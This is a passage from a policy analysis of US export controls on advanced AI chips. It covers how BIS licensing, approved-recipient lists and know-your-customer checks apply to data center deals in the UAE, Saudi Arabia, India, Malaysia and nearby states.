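Secret terms can still be enforceable, because BIS knows what it asked for and can refuse the next license if a company falls short. But outsiders can't tell whether a new tenant or a late report would be a breach, so Congress and the press can't judge whether BIS is being lenient.

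In January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online. After American and Emirati officials met in March to discuss export controls, the State Department reaffirmed the UAE's access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance" (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026). Reports of the first deliveries under the framework followed in May, six months after the approval. In December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first phase was complete, with two buildings for the 200 megawatts.

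### The rule of July 2026

In July 2026 BIS moved from licensing G42's purchases to putting the company on a list of approved recipients. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, gives quite different permissions to different recipients:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Standing permission | None |
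| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with subsidiaries | No license | Standing permission | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud) and Core42 | No license | Not included | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | License, with favorable review | Not included | None |
| Any other company | License, or apply to join the list | Apply to join the list | None |

The third column refers to License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing permission that covers some military and dual-use goods. A data center builder might use it to import thermal cameras for site security.

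BIS left state-owned corporations and government contractors out of the government's approval, so a ministry can import chips freely but a company it owns can't. BIS also covered the American companies' subsidiaries automatically, while for G42 it named particular firms. It didn't name the data center developer Khazna, which could probably house G42's servers but would need a license to import its own.

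A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

The BIS rule doesn't limit how many chips a listed company may receive. The reported quota may still apply through the framework between the governments, but an exporter can't look that up. G42 has a reason to take as many deliveries as it can before April, since the expiry doesn't affect machines it already has.

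Some restrictions on use remain after the approval. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues) advises exporters that the party finally receiving the chips and every end user must be on the list, not just the purchaser. A tenant that rents server time never receives the chips, so it probably isn't an end user in this sense, but separate rules on end use cover some tenants. The law firm Covington notes that chips going to a listed company would still need a license if the exporter knew the buyer would use them to train a model for a Chinese company's military-intelligence work.

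#### When G42's approval ends

The deadline for G42 and Core42 is April 6, 2027. BIS gives that date in both the rule's preamble and the note to the table of approved companies. Egan and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, give April 10 instead.

More importantly, the preamble and the note differ on what happens on April 6. In the preamble, BIS writes that the two companies will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. In the note, which is part of the regulation, BIS says the approval "shall automatically expire" on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and doesn't mention US companies.

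Under a literal reading of the regulation, G42 could sell a majority stake to an American investor in March and still lose its approval in April if BIS didn't publish a notice. BIS presumably intends to publish one if the companies meet the condition, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

BIS also didn't define "U.S. companies", which could mean companies incorporated in the United States, headquartered there or owned by Americans. Headquarters would be the natural test, though nothing in the rule confirms it. BIS described the eight listed American firms as "U.S.-headquartered", and its rules on China also depend on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

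### What American ownership would change

US law already applies to G42's chips because BIS keeps jurisdiction over them wherever they go. The condition would also bring the company under US law, to an extent that depends on which definition of "U.S. company" BIS accepts.

If G42 set up a holding company in Delaware and moved its shares there, the holding company would be an American legal person with duties of its own. For example, according to Covington, a US person may need a license to support the training of AI models for Chinese companies if it knows that the models are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This duty applies to US persons in addition to the rules on shipping chips. But the managers, machines and bank accounts could all remain in Abu Dhabi, leaving an American court little to seize.

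An American majority owner would change more, because it would appoint the board, see the internal accounts and be able to dismiss managers. BIS could also penalize the owner itself for breaches the owner knew about. If the owner refused a BIS request for customer records that Emirati law protects, it would put its large American business at risk. In the earlier inequality, this makes detection more likely and the sanction *S* larger.

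The UAE, as host state, would keep its powers. American ownership doesn't give American inspectors the right to enter a site in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE could still close the site or forbid the staff to hand over data. An owner with billions of dollars invested there might also prefer to settle a problem quietly.

TNW argues that ownership is attractive because it's the only arrangement that needs no renewal, and that it turns a license into a property right. That seems too strong, because the UAE's new status is purely administrative and Washington can revise it quickly at any time, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. But an American parent would have more influence in Washington than an Emirati one, and might persuade officials to leave the status unchanged. So the change that gives BIS more power over G42 could also make BIS less willing to use it.

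G42 has moved only tentatively toward American ownership. It already had American investors, including the private equity firm Silver Lake and Microsoft, which invested under an assurance agreement with the US and UAE governments. Core42 was expanding in the United States before the rule. In May 2026 it leased 20 megawatts of data center capacity in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026).

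Within a week of the rule taking effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was a new company in the United States. G42's executives had made no final decision, and the company declined to comment on confidential discussions. In its public statement on the July rule, G42 welcomed the approval and didn't mention the condition.

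### Humain

Humain's ownership is simpler than G42's because the Saudi state controls it. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the state oil company Aramco holds a 49% stake, while the trade magazine MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes Humain as "PIF-owned", referring to the Public Investment Fund. Humain and DataVolt are building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast.

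Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) lists xAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Adobe and Cisco among Humain's partners.

The tenants are less clear. In October 2026 Humain announced the 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first processors were due by the end of the year. BIS may well know who the customer is, but the public can't tell whether that customer has made any safety commitments of its own.

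Humain may also have a financial stake in some of its tenants. It is planning a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said it will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers for some of their computing or to set up a workforce in the country. Humain would then be checking tenants whose success it profits from. That isn't unusual in this industry, but it's a reason not to rely on Humain's checks alone.

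Humain's published security terms are the same phrase about "rigorous" requirements that covers G42, but its legal position is different. Saudi Arabia remains in Group D:4, for missile technology concerns, and has no list of approved recipients, so Humain needs a license for advanced chips. BIS can reconsider each time Humain wants more than its existing approval covers, while the next fixed decision for G42 is in April 2027.

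That leverage could last for years, because Humain has barely started. Its 35,000 chips would draw about 109 megawatts at the rate of 3.1 kilowatts each:

35,000 × 3.1 kW ≈ 109 MW
109 ÷ 1,900 ≈ 6%

The November 2025 approval covers about 6% of what Humain plans for 2030. Humain still needs approval for the other 94%, so it has a lot to lose by cheating. It would have less to lose if the plan shrank, and the money isn't in place yet. On November 8, 2026, a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Less than half is for processors, enough for about 25 megawatts, and the rest is for grid connections sized for up to 1 gigawatt.

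Humain is also looking for outside investors. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside investment both pays for construction and prepares the company for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". Amin wants to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029. A New York listing would require audited accounts and subject Humain to American securities law, though it wouldn't make Humain a US company. Investors could sue if the company hid a serious export violation, which would give it a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on BIS.

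### The war with Iran

After American and Israeli airstrikes in the war that began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon was still reporting disruption to its cloud services in the region in September.

In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that threatened Stargate UAE by name and included a map of its supposed site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map showed the correct location, near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

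Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported in September that state-backed companies had kept building the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect workers, and Humain said its own plans were on schedule. But six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the campus plan, and that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country, some of them underground, instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said that work was going ahead as planned and that the specifics were under continuous review.

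Spreading the campus across many sites makes sense as a defense against missiles but makes the security terms harder to check. An American official can visit a single campus in a day, but a dozen sites would require a dozen visits, and any that hold Emirati military data would probably be the hardest to enter. Those sites may also have the broadest permission, since the July rule lets the armed forces receive chips without a license or an expiry date.

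The July rule doesn't tie the chips to a site. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42. If G42 moved servers from Abu Dhabi to its own building in Fujairah without changing the user or the use, the move would be neither a reexport nor an in-country transfer. The unpublished reporting requirements may well require G42 to disclose such a move, and it matters a great deal whether they do.

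BIS justified the UAE's new status under the July rule partly by citing the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. According to the Wall Street Journal, Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began. A status granted partly for military help is harder to withdraw over a computing breach, because doing so would also offend an ally whose bases American forces use.

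### The case for the deals and the case against

The Commerce Department argues that exports to the Gulf promote American dominance in AI. If Gulf ministries and companies run on American chips and cloud services, they have less need for Chinese ones, and Washington keeps influence over what they buy next. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, defended the UAE deal in a congressional hearing in February 2026. He said that the United States wants to export AI chips and that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system for American officials.

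BIS also describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and keeps an export control officer there. This evidence is relevant but somewhat indirect, because a customs service that is good at stopping missile parts may not know who is logged in to a data center. The UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, dismissed the fear that Gulf chips open a route to China and said the country was ahead of schedule on a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

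The critics are mostly Democrats in Congress, who question Washington's motives as well as the security of the deals. The Senate Banking Committee's minority staff listed the end of the AI Diffusion Rule in a timeline alongside a fast-track program for foreign investors, which UAE officials welcomed. At the February hearing, Democrats brought up a deal in which a company with ties to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial. The two sides agreed on the sale in January 2025, just before Trump's second term began, and the Commerce Department approved the chips later that year. Helberg answered that the suggestion of a favor made sense only if the UAE couldn't have got the technology any other way. TNW sets out the sequence but asserts no connection, and notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

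The objection about motives matters for enforcement even if Helberg is right about why Washington approved the chips. After a breach, the same officials would have to decide whether to cut off a company whose chairman has links to the president's family business, runs the national security of a wartime ally and oversees investment in American data centers. Those are all reasons to expect a lower *a*, the chance that someone acts on a breach.

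The expiry date is the best answer to that worry, because officials who would hesitate to punish an ally could let G42's approval lapse on April 6. Refusing to renew it needn't stop OpenAI or Oracle from importing chips, since their approvals don't expire. But this is true only if the American companies own the servers at Stargate UAE. If G42 owns them, a refusal would also delay OpenAI's access to computing power, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to lobby for an extension.

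## The deals in India and Southeast Asia

The Gulf campuses are based on agreements between governments, but companies have mostly made the deals in India and Southeast Asia among themselves. Their promises are therefore private contract terms, which apply in addition to the export rules for each country. Under those rules, an Indian company has generally been able to buy advanced American chips without a license since November 19, 2026, while a Malaysian company needs one.

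### American companies in India

Google is building its largest AI hub outside the United States in Visakhapatnam, a port city in the southeastern state of Andhra Pradesh, and plans to spend about $15 billion on it from 2026 to 2030. DW reported that, according to Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, the campus will start at 1 gigawatt and grow to several. The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026) reports that the campus is due to open in 2028 and that some residents oppose it because they fear environmental harm.

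AdaniConneX and the telecoms company Airtel will build the infrastructure for Google's site, according to IndBiz's *Google, Adani and Airtel join forces*, a page on an Indian government website. AdaniConneX is a joint venture of the Indian conglomerate Adani Enterprises and the data center company EdgeConneX, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Lines Up $15 Billion AI Data Hub*. TelecomTalk reports that Airtel and Google will jointly set up a data center and a landing station for undersea cables. The chips will presumably belong to Google, which says it is bringing its "full AI stack" to the city. If so, its Indian partners would control the building and the power supply, while Google would keep control of the machines, the customer accounts and the logs.

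In its account of the groundbreaking, Google promises the area new transmission lines, clean drinking water, contracts for local suppliers, and GPS navigation for more than 1,000 members of the fishing community. It doesn't mention which customers it would turn away or who may inspect the site. The closest thing to a security term is in *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment*, where Google promises to build the campus to the same standards as the data centers behind Search and YouTube. Those standards are probably high, but an outsider couldn't tell whether Google had met them.

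OpenAI has a smaller deal with the Tata Group, India's largest conglomerate. It will be the first customer of HyperVault, the data center business of the group's IT company, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). OpenAI is starting with 100 megawatts and may go up to 1 gigawatt. At the 3.1 kilowatts per processor implied by Humain's plans, 100 megawatts would run about 32,000 processors. If each counts for 40,000 TPP, that is roughly 1.3 billion TPP, more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed for all of India under ordinary licenses.

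TCS will provide the site and OpenAI will use it to train and run large models, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Access Up to 1 GW AI Compute Capacity*. It is less clear who will own the processors. TechloMedia's *OpenAI Bets Big on India with Tata Data Center Deal* (2026) reports that HyperVault, which is backed by the private equity firm TPG, has about ₹180 billion (around $2 billion) of planned investment. Stargate UAE costs $30 billion for a gigawatt, and at that rate 100 megawatts would cost $3 billion. So unless HyperVault borrows heavily, it can probably pay for buildings and power but not the chips, which OpenAI or another company would have to buy.

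OpenAI says the capacity is designed for "data residency, security, and long-term domestic capability". Data residency means keeping users' data inside the country, which is a promise to India. It does little for the US government and might even hinder it, if the records American officials wanted to see had to stay in India.

If OpenAI trains large models there, their weights will be in a building that an Indian company runs. The export control on weights is gone, so their protection depends mainly on the private agreement between OpenAI and TCS.

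Microsoft announced a $17.5 billion program for India in December 2025, covering 2026 to 2029. The money is for cloud and AI infrastructure, training people and running costs, so the total is only a rough guide to how many chips Microsoft will install. Amazon is also expanding its cloud business in the country. Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026) puts India's pipeline of data center investment at $160 billion, and IANS's *Govt expects $200 billion investment potential in India's data centre industry* (2026) reports that the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, expects about $200 billion.

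All four American companies signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024. The commitments apply to the developer, so they cover a model trained in Visakhapatnam as well as one trained in Iowa. But they don't give India, as the host state, a right to see the test results.

### India under US rules

The AI Diffusion Rule put India in its middle tier. The November 2026 rule abolished the tiers and left India off the list of five countries whose buyers need a license. India has also been in Group A:5 since 2018.

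India and the UAE are both in Group A:5, but India is now in a better position because its buyers don't need to be on a list of approved recipients or divide up a quota. The two main exceptions are that Indian subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need a license and that the worldwide control on remote access also applies in India.

This arrangement is probably good enough for the American cloud companies, since the US government can punish them at home. It is less effective for an Indian company that buys its own chips. BIS approves nothing in advance, so it has no opportunity to ask for customer checks or inspections. BIS would have to discover a breach afterwards and then punish a company that may have few assets in the United States.

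Washington's one remaining large threat is to add India to the list of five. India could lose a lot if that happened during a $200 billion building program. Listing the country would be clumsy, since it would punish every Indian buyer for what one of them did. But the threat gives the Indian government a reason to police its companies that it wouldn't have if India's status were permanent.

So far the government has concentrated on attracting data centers. In ANI's *AI Data Centres* (2026), the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls them India's next growth engine and describes efforts to speed up land, energy and regulatory approvals. Andhra Pradesh wants 6 gigawatts of data centers by 2029, six times the first phase of Google's campus. In return, the companies mostly advertise economic benefits, such as jobs, power lines, local purchasing and data that stays in the country. India's national AI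 governance guidelines are voluntary. A state government competing for investment has little reason to ask a developer difficult questions about its tenants, and the US rules don't currently require it to.

### Johor and its Chinese customers

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is the fastest-growing data center hub in Southeast Asia. Malaysia as a whole has approved 117 data center projects. Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* that 55 are in operation. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the 117 projects have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts.

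Malaysia currently has about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, or 6% of the maximum, according to Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Teoh's industry sources estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market. Chinese companies haven't been able to import the most advanced American chips directly since 2022, and many have turned to renting them in Southeast Asia.

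The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a tenant at a site owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, operated Nvidia chips on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over alleged chip diversion, which it denies. If the Times is right, a Malaysian landlord had custody of American chips that a Singaporean group controlled and a Chinese company used. Malaysia's exit controls would not have detected this arrangement, because it does not require moving the chips.

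The November rule targeted this kind of arrangement. BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims significant but contestable. The requirements going forward are clearer. A data center that already provides significant computing power to Chinese companies needs a license within 90 days of the rule taking effect, by February 17, 2027, or it may "face future export restrictions."

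The rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is low by Johor's standards:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 40,000 TPP per chip = 300 chips
300 × 3.1 kW ≈ 0.9 MW

Half of Malaysia's capacity is 700 megawatts. Much of that must be ordinary cloud computing without advanced chips, but a single building full of AI servers could exceed the threshold many times over. BIS also adds up the computing power of linked data centers, so spreading a customer's computing across them doesn't change the total.

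Some of the Chinese demand may survive. The license requirement doesn't apply to computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for each user, as long as the required reports are filed. This exemption could matter in Malaysia, where some data centers host social media and online shopping services. Mustaffa's industry sources expect operators with established clients and a broad range of services to suffer less than those that planned around Chinese demand for AI.

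Some of the planned capacity is also speculative. A person who had managed a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that operators contract for large amounts of electricity in advance, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients, because fixing the price can be worth more than the penalty for not using the power. He thought that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the new rules. He may be right, though some of it might never have been built even without them.

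#### Nvidia's cap

The most specific known terms for Malaysian sites come from the chip supplier Nvidia, which requires its cloud partners, including YTL, to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer.

Nvidia's 49% limit on Chinese customers was never meant to keep Chinese companies from using the chips. It is roughly in line with the industry's estimate that half of Malaysia's capacity serves China, so it can't have reduced that total by much. It is also far looser than the BIS threshold. If an operator measured the 49% in megawatts, a 100-megawatt AI site could give Chinese customers 49 megawatts and still comply with its Nvidia contract, though that is about 50 times the amount that now requires a license. Operators can therefore no longer rely on their Nvidia contracts to keep them within the rules.

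### What Malaysia can check

Malaysia doesn't require a license to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit for high-performance American AI chips leaving the country. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that the permit covers exports, reexports, and chips that only pass through. Malaysian regulations don't require data centers to reveal their end users.

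The permit helps against one kind of diversion, undeclared shipments. It makes them an offense in Malaysia, so Malaysian customs officers can act without waiting for Washington or having to enforce American law. But the permit office learns of a shipment only if someone applies. To notice chips that left without a permit, the government would need to know which chips had come in, and because Malaysia has no import license, it has to rely on customs papers for that.

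The gap became obvious in November 2026. On November 10 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had formally asked for one. Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again, and that its routine visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant didn't mean it had cleared the company. On November 18 Johari wanted to see the manifests for any reexport before going further. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

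His caution is reasonable, but the other governments were waiting too. Singapore's authorities said on November 12 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia had received no formal request from either country but would collaborate. The United States had suspicions about machines it couldn't inspect, while Malaysia could inspect them but was waiting for evidence. Of the four conditions for enforceability, detection and authority were both present, but in different countries.

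By early December Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers so that it could enforce the restrictions, according to related coverage listed in The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). This seems the right request, because the list would give Malaysia a substitute for the import records it doesn't collect and leave it just as open to investors.

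#### The blacklisting

BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List in November. In response, Malaysia's trade ministry had the country's investment authority tell data center operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

Malaysia's advice goes further than American law alone because it covers renting a hall and selling electricity to a listed company. A Malaysian landlord who does only that isn't obviously supplying the company with American goods. The advice isn't binding, though the ministry also promised action against anyone who broke the law.

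BIS listed three of the companies under Malaysia, but the Malaysian ministry could find only two. The third, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary and neither runs nor rents a data center in Malaysia, according to the investment authority's records. The error was small and easy to correct, but BIS made it about a group it had been investigating for some time, which suggests that local company registers are worth consulting.

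### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

In the Megaspeed affair, the parent company was based in Singapore but the data centre was not, so Singapore's company and fraud law is more relevant than its customs checks. Singapore's export control list follows lists agreed by groups of countries, so American restrictions on AI chips don't automatically become Singaporean law. But lying to a supplier is a crime there whatever the goods. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment.

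Fraud requires deception, so a Singaporean company that openly told its supplier it would rent chips to Chinese customers wouldn't be committing it. The American rule from November may make fraud cases easier to bring, even though Singapore has no duty to enforce it. A supplier that has to worry about its own knowledge will ask who the tenants are, and a false answer could then be a crime in Singapore. It's unclear whether Singapore's prosecutors would want to bring such cases, and the complaint about limited American help suggests that cooperation needs to improve.

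Singapore's ministries responded to the license requirement by talking to affected companies and to US officials about its scope. They are exploring ways to give Singaporean companies and other legitimate businesses "trusted access" to advanced chips. This might resemble the UAE's list of approved recipients. Singapore would be a strong candidate because it has capable institutions and close security ties with the United States. But the Gulf precedent involved very large investments in America, which Singapore may be reluctant to match.

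Thailand and Indonesia have so far come into the dispute mainly through the same corporate group, Megaspeed, which has a Thai and an Indonesian company on the Entity List. Buyers in both countries face the same American license requirement as buyers in Malaysia, but Malaysian permit officials can do nothing about chips in Bangkok or Jakarta. Getting a full picture of a group with companies in four countries requires the records of all four, and at present the supplier is more likely to have them than any host government.

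Steven Okun and Noemie Viterale of the consultancy APAC Advisors argue that companies in Singapore and Malaysia have tried to take part in both the American and the Chinese technology ecosystems. Greg Poling of CSIS expects the choice between the two to become "progressively harder" until companies have to decide. EconoTimes reads the rule more narrowly, as tests for particular shipments and uses that leave a company free to keep Chinese customers. That reading is legally correct, and Washington will not object if a Malaysian operator hosts a Chinese bank's ordinary website on one floor. Running such a mixed business becomes harder once a lender or an American customer wants proof that the floors are separate.

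### How lenders, operators and governments reacted

By November 13, three days before BIS announced the rule, banking executives had told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia had stalled, with delays likely to last up to six months. One investment banker said that once the United States starts an investigation, "no lender will touch you." YTL Power, which holds YTL's data center business, lost about RM5.5 billion that week, an eighth of its market value.

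Lenders can impose a sanction much faster than a government can, because they can act on suspicion and need no legal authority. An operator that stands to lose RM5.5 billion over a tenant has a strong reason to check its tenants. But lenders penalize operators for being investigated, which is only loosely related to breaking a promise. A careful operator whose tenant attracts a journalist may suffer as much as a careless one, while an operator that nobody examines faces no penalty.

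The approval figures suggest that the boom had already slowed before the November rule. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data center and cloud investment in the first half of 2026 and RM123.5 billion in the first nine months. That leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, well below the average of about RM48 billion for each of the first two. Approvals are uneven and one quarter doesn't prove much, but the November rule can't have caused a drop in the third quarter. The head of a property consultancy told Mustaffa that capital hadn't left Johor but had become more selective, and that projects with many Chinese customers or no clear way to comply could struggle to raise money.

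The Malaysian government has been fairly accommodating. Johari told data center operators to comply and said the rules would give investors clear direction. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the status of data centers that serve third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Once the requirements were official, the ministry would pass them on to all 117 projects.

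On December 1, Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips American companies produce in Malaysia go only to the United States. It would not accept conditions that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. He was talking about chips made in Malaysia, but the November rule covers chips that data centers there import.

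So his answer doesn't settle whether Malaysia accepts the limits on Chinese tenants. BIS can refuse a license without Malaysia's agreement, but it needs Malaysian help to find out what happens inside a data center after the chips arrive. A government that has promised to keep Chinese investors welcome may find some requests for that help hard to grant.

On December 6 Anwar said that he had told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the effects, since tens of thousands of jobs could be at stake. He had also raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and hoped that the members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, would take a common position, which he said would strengthen their arguments with other countries. Sharing customs and company records would help enforcement more, but a common bargaining position doesn't require members to do that.

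### The threatened tax on building abroad

On November 20, the day after the rule took effect, President Trump said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that he hadn't yet discussed it with his officials. He gave no rate or date, and the only project he singled out was in Finland.

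Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied on television that some services need to run close to the businesses and consumers who use them. He distinguished these from training the most advanced models, according to Prokerala's *Microsoft defends overseas data centres after Trump threatens penalties*. Neither he nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who appeared on the same program, named India as a target. But the tax would hit projects like India's largest, and OpenAI intends to use its capacity there partly for training.

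Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research house, estimated that American cloud giants could move about 36% of their overseas capacity home. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports that, applied to Malaysia, this would affect about 10% of the country's planned capacity. These figures imply that the American giants account for about 28% of what Malaysia plans to build (10 ÷ 36). Most of the rest would belong to companies that don't automatically avoid the license requirement, although a local landlord can still avoid it by finding an American tenant that brings its own chips.

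The tax would work against the November rule by making the American companies that BIS exempted in the five countries less willing to build there. Trump argued that China would otherwise take all the data centers. His argument is hard to follow for sites that American companies own and run, but somewhat plausible for buildings where they only rent space.

If American companies stayed away from Johor, BIS could still decide which Malaysian companies got chips. If they stayed away from India, though, Indian companies could buy the chips without anyone's permission, and the United States would have replaced operators it can punish with ones it can't. It would then have good reason to put India on the list.

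### The regions compared

Pablo Chavez of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined four Gulf deals in *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025). He describes a hybrid form of sovereignty, in which the host pays for and houses the infrastructure while American firms often keep control of the cloud operations, the chips and the models. The division of control varied even within Saudi Arabia. Amazon was to run its own servers at its planned "AI Zone", while Humain was to own and operate everything at the separate sites it planned with Nvidia.

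The table extends the comparison to India and Malaysia. Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia face the same US license requirement as Malaysia.

| Host state | Who owns the chips | Who has physical custody | Whose license applies | Which terms are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | American companies for about four-fifths of the reported quota, G42 for the rest | G42 and its data center company, Khazna | No US license for listed recipients; G42's approval expires April 6, 2027 | The list of recipients and one sentence on "rigorous" security and reporting |
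| Saudi Arabia | Humain, or Amazon for the servers it runs | Humain; undisclosed for the Amazon site | US license for Humain's purchases | The same sentence |
| India | Probably Google in Visakhapatnam; undisclosed for the Tata site | Google with AdaniConneX and Airtel; TCS | No US license for most buyers | General wording on security and data residency |
| Malaysia | Tenants and cloud companies of several nationalities | Local landlords such as YTL, and the tenants | US license unless the buyer is American; Malaysian permit to take chips out | The permit rule and Nvidia's 49% cap |

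Custody is where the regions resemble each other most, since a local company controls the building nearly everywhere, whoever owns the chips.

A license can impose terms without making them public. Chavez expected the licenses for the Gulf to ban Chinese technology and staff, require logs that the United States could audit, and give American officials a right to inspect. The Commerce Department's one sentence mentions none of these terms, though the licenses may well include them. Most buyers in India don't need a license, so the United States can't use one to impose such terms on them, publicly or secretly. Outsiders can read the most about the rules in Malaysia, largely because the scandal there made ministers and bankers explain them. Malaysian buyers now have to apply for licenses too, and BIS could use those to ask for the customer records that Malaysian law has never required.

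## Know-your-customer rules for rented computing power

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are duties to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the computing power. Banks have had such duties for decades, mainly to catch money laundering, but the duties are newer for data centers. Malaysian law doesn't make operators reveal their end users, and until November 2026 US export law mostly didn't regulate chip rentals. Data centers were already expected to check their customers, though. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's note from February, describes an exchange in which data centers get controlled chips and in return uphold US security limits by investigating whom they deal with.

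### What a customer check consists of

A full check has six parts. The operator does most of the work, but much of the information belongs to somebody else.

| Part | What goes in | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registration papers, address, source of payment | The customer and its home company register | Whether to open an account |
| Ownership | Shareholders up to the ultimate parent, and where that parent has its headquarters | The customer, and registers in each country along the chain | Whether US limits on Chinese companies apply |
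| Purpose | What the customer plans to run | The customer | Whether the use is allowed or exempt |
| Volume | Number and type of chips, converted into TPP | The operator | Whether the customer is above a legal threshold |
| Monitoring | Changes in owner, use or volume | The operator and the customer | Whether to continue, ask again or suspend |
| Reporting | A summary of the rest | The operator or exporter, then BIS | Whether BIS grants a license or investigates |

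The volume of computing a customer rents is the easiest thing for the operator to check, since the operator bills for it. Ownership is harder because the operator depends on the customer's papers and on registers in countries where it has no standing. Purpose may be the hardest, because the operator often has only the customer's word for it. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Tan (2026) notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy, though they have the technical means to do so.

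Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 H100s from an operator in Johor. Its papers show a parent in Jakarta with no Chinese owner, so the operator opens the account. Six months later the parent sells the company to a firm headquartered in Shenzhen. The machines, staff and invoices stay the same, but US rules now restrict the customer, and an operator that checked ownership only at the start would miss the change.

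Many tenants sublet their computing capacity. The operator then knows its tenant but not necessarily the users, so any check on the users is only as good as the tenant's. On paper, the November 2026 rule addresses this by covering "direct or indirect" access to computing power.

### How renting came under the export rules

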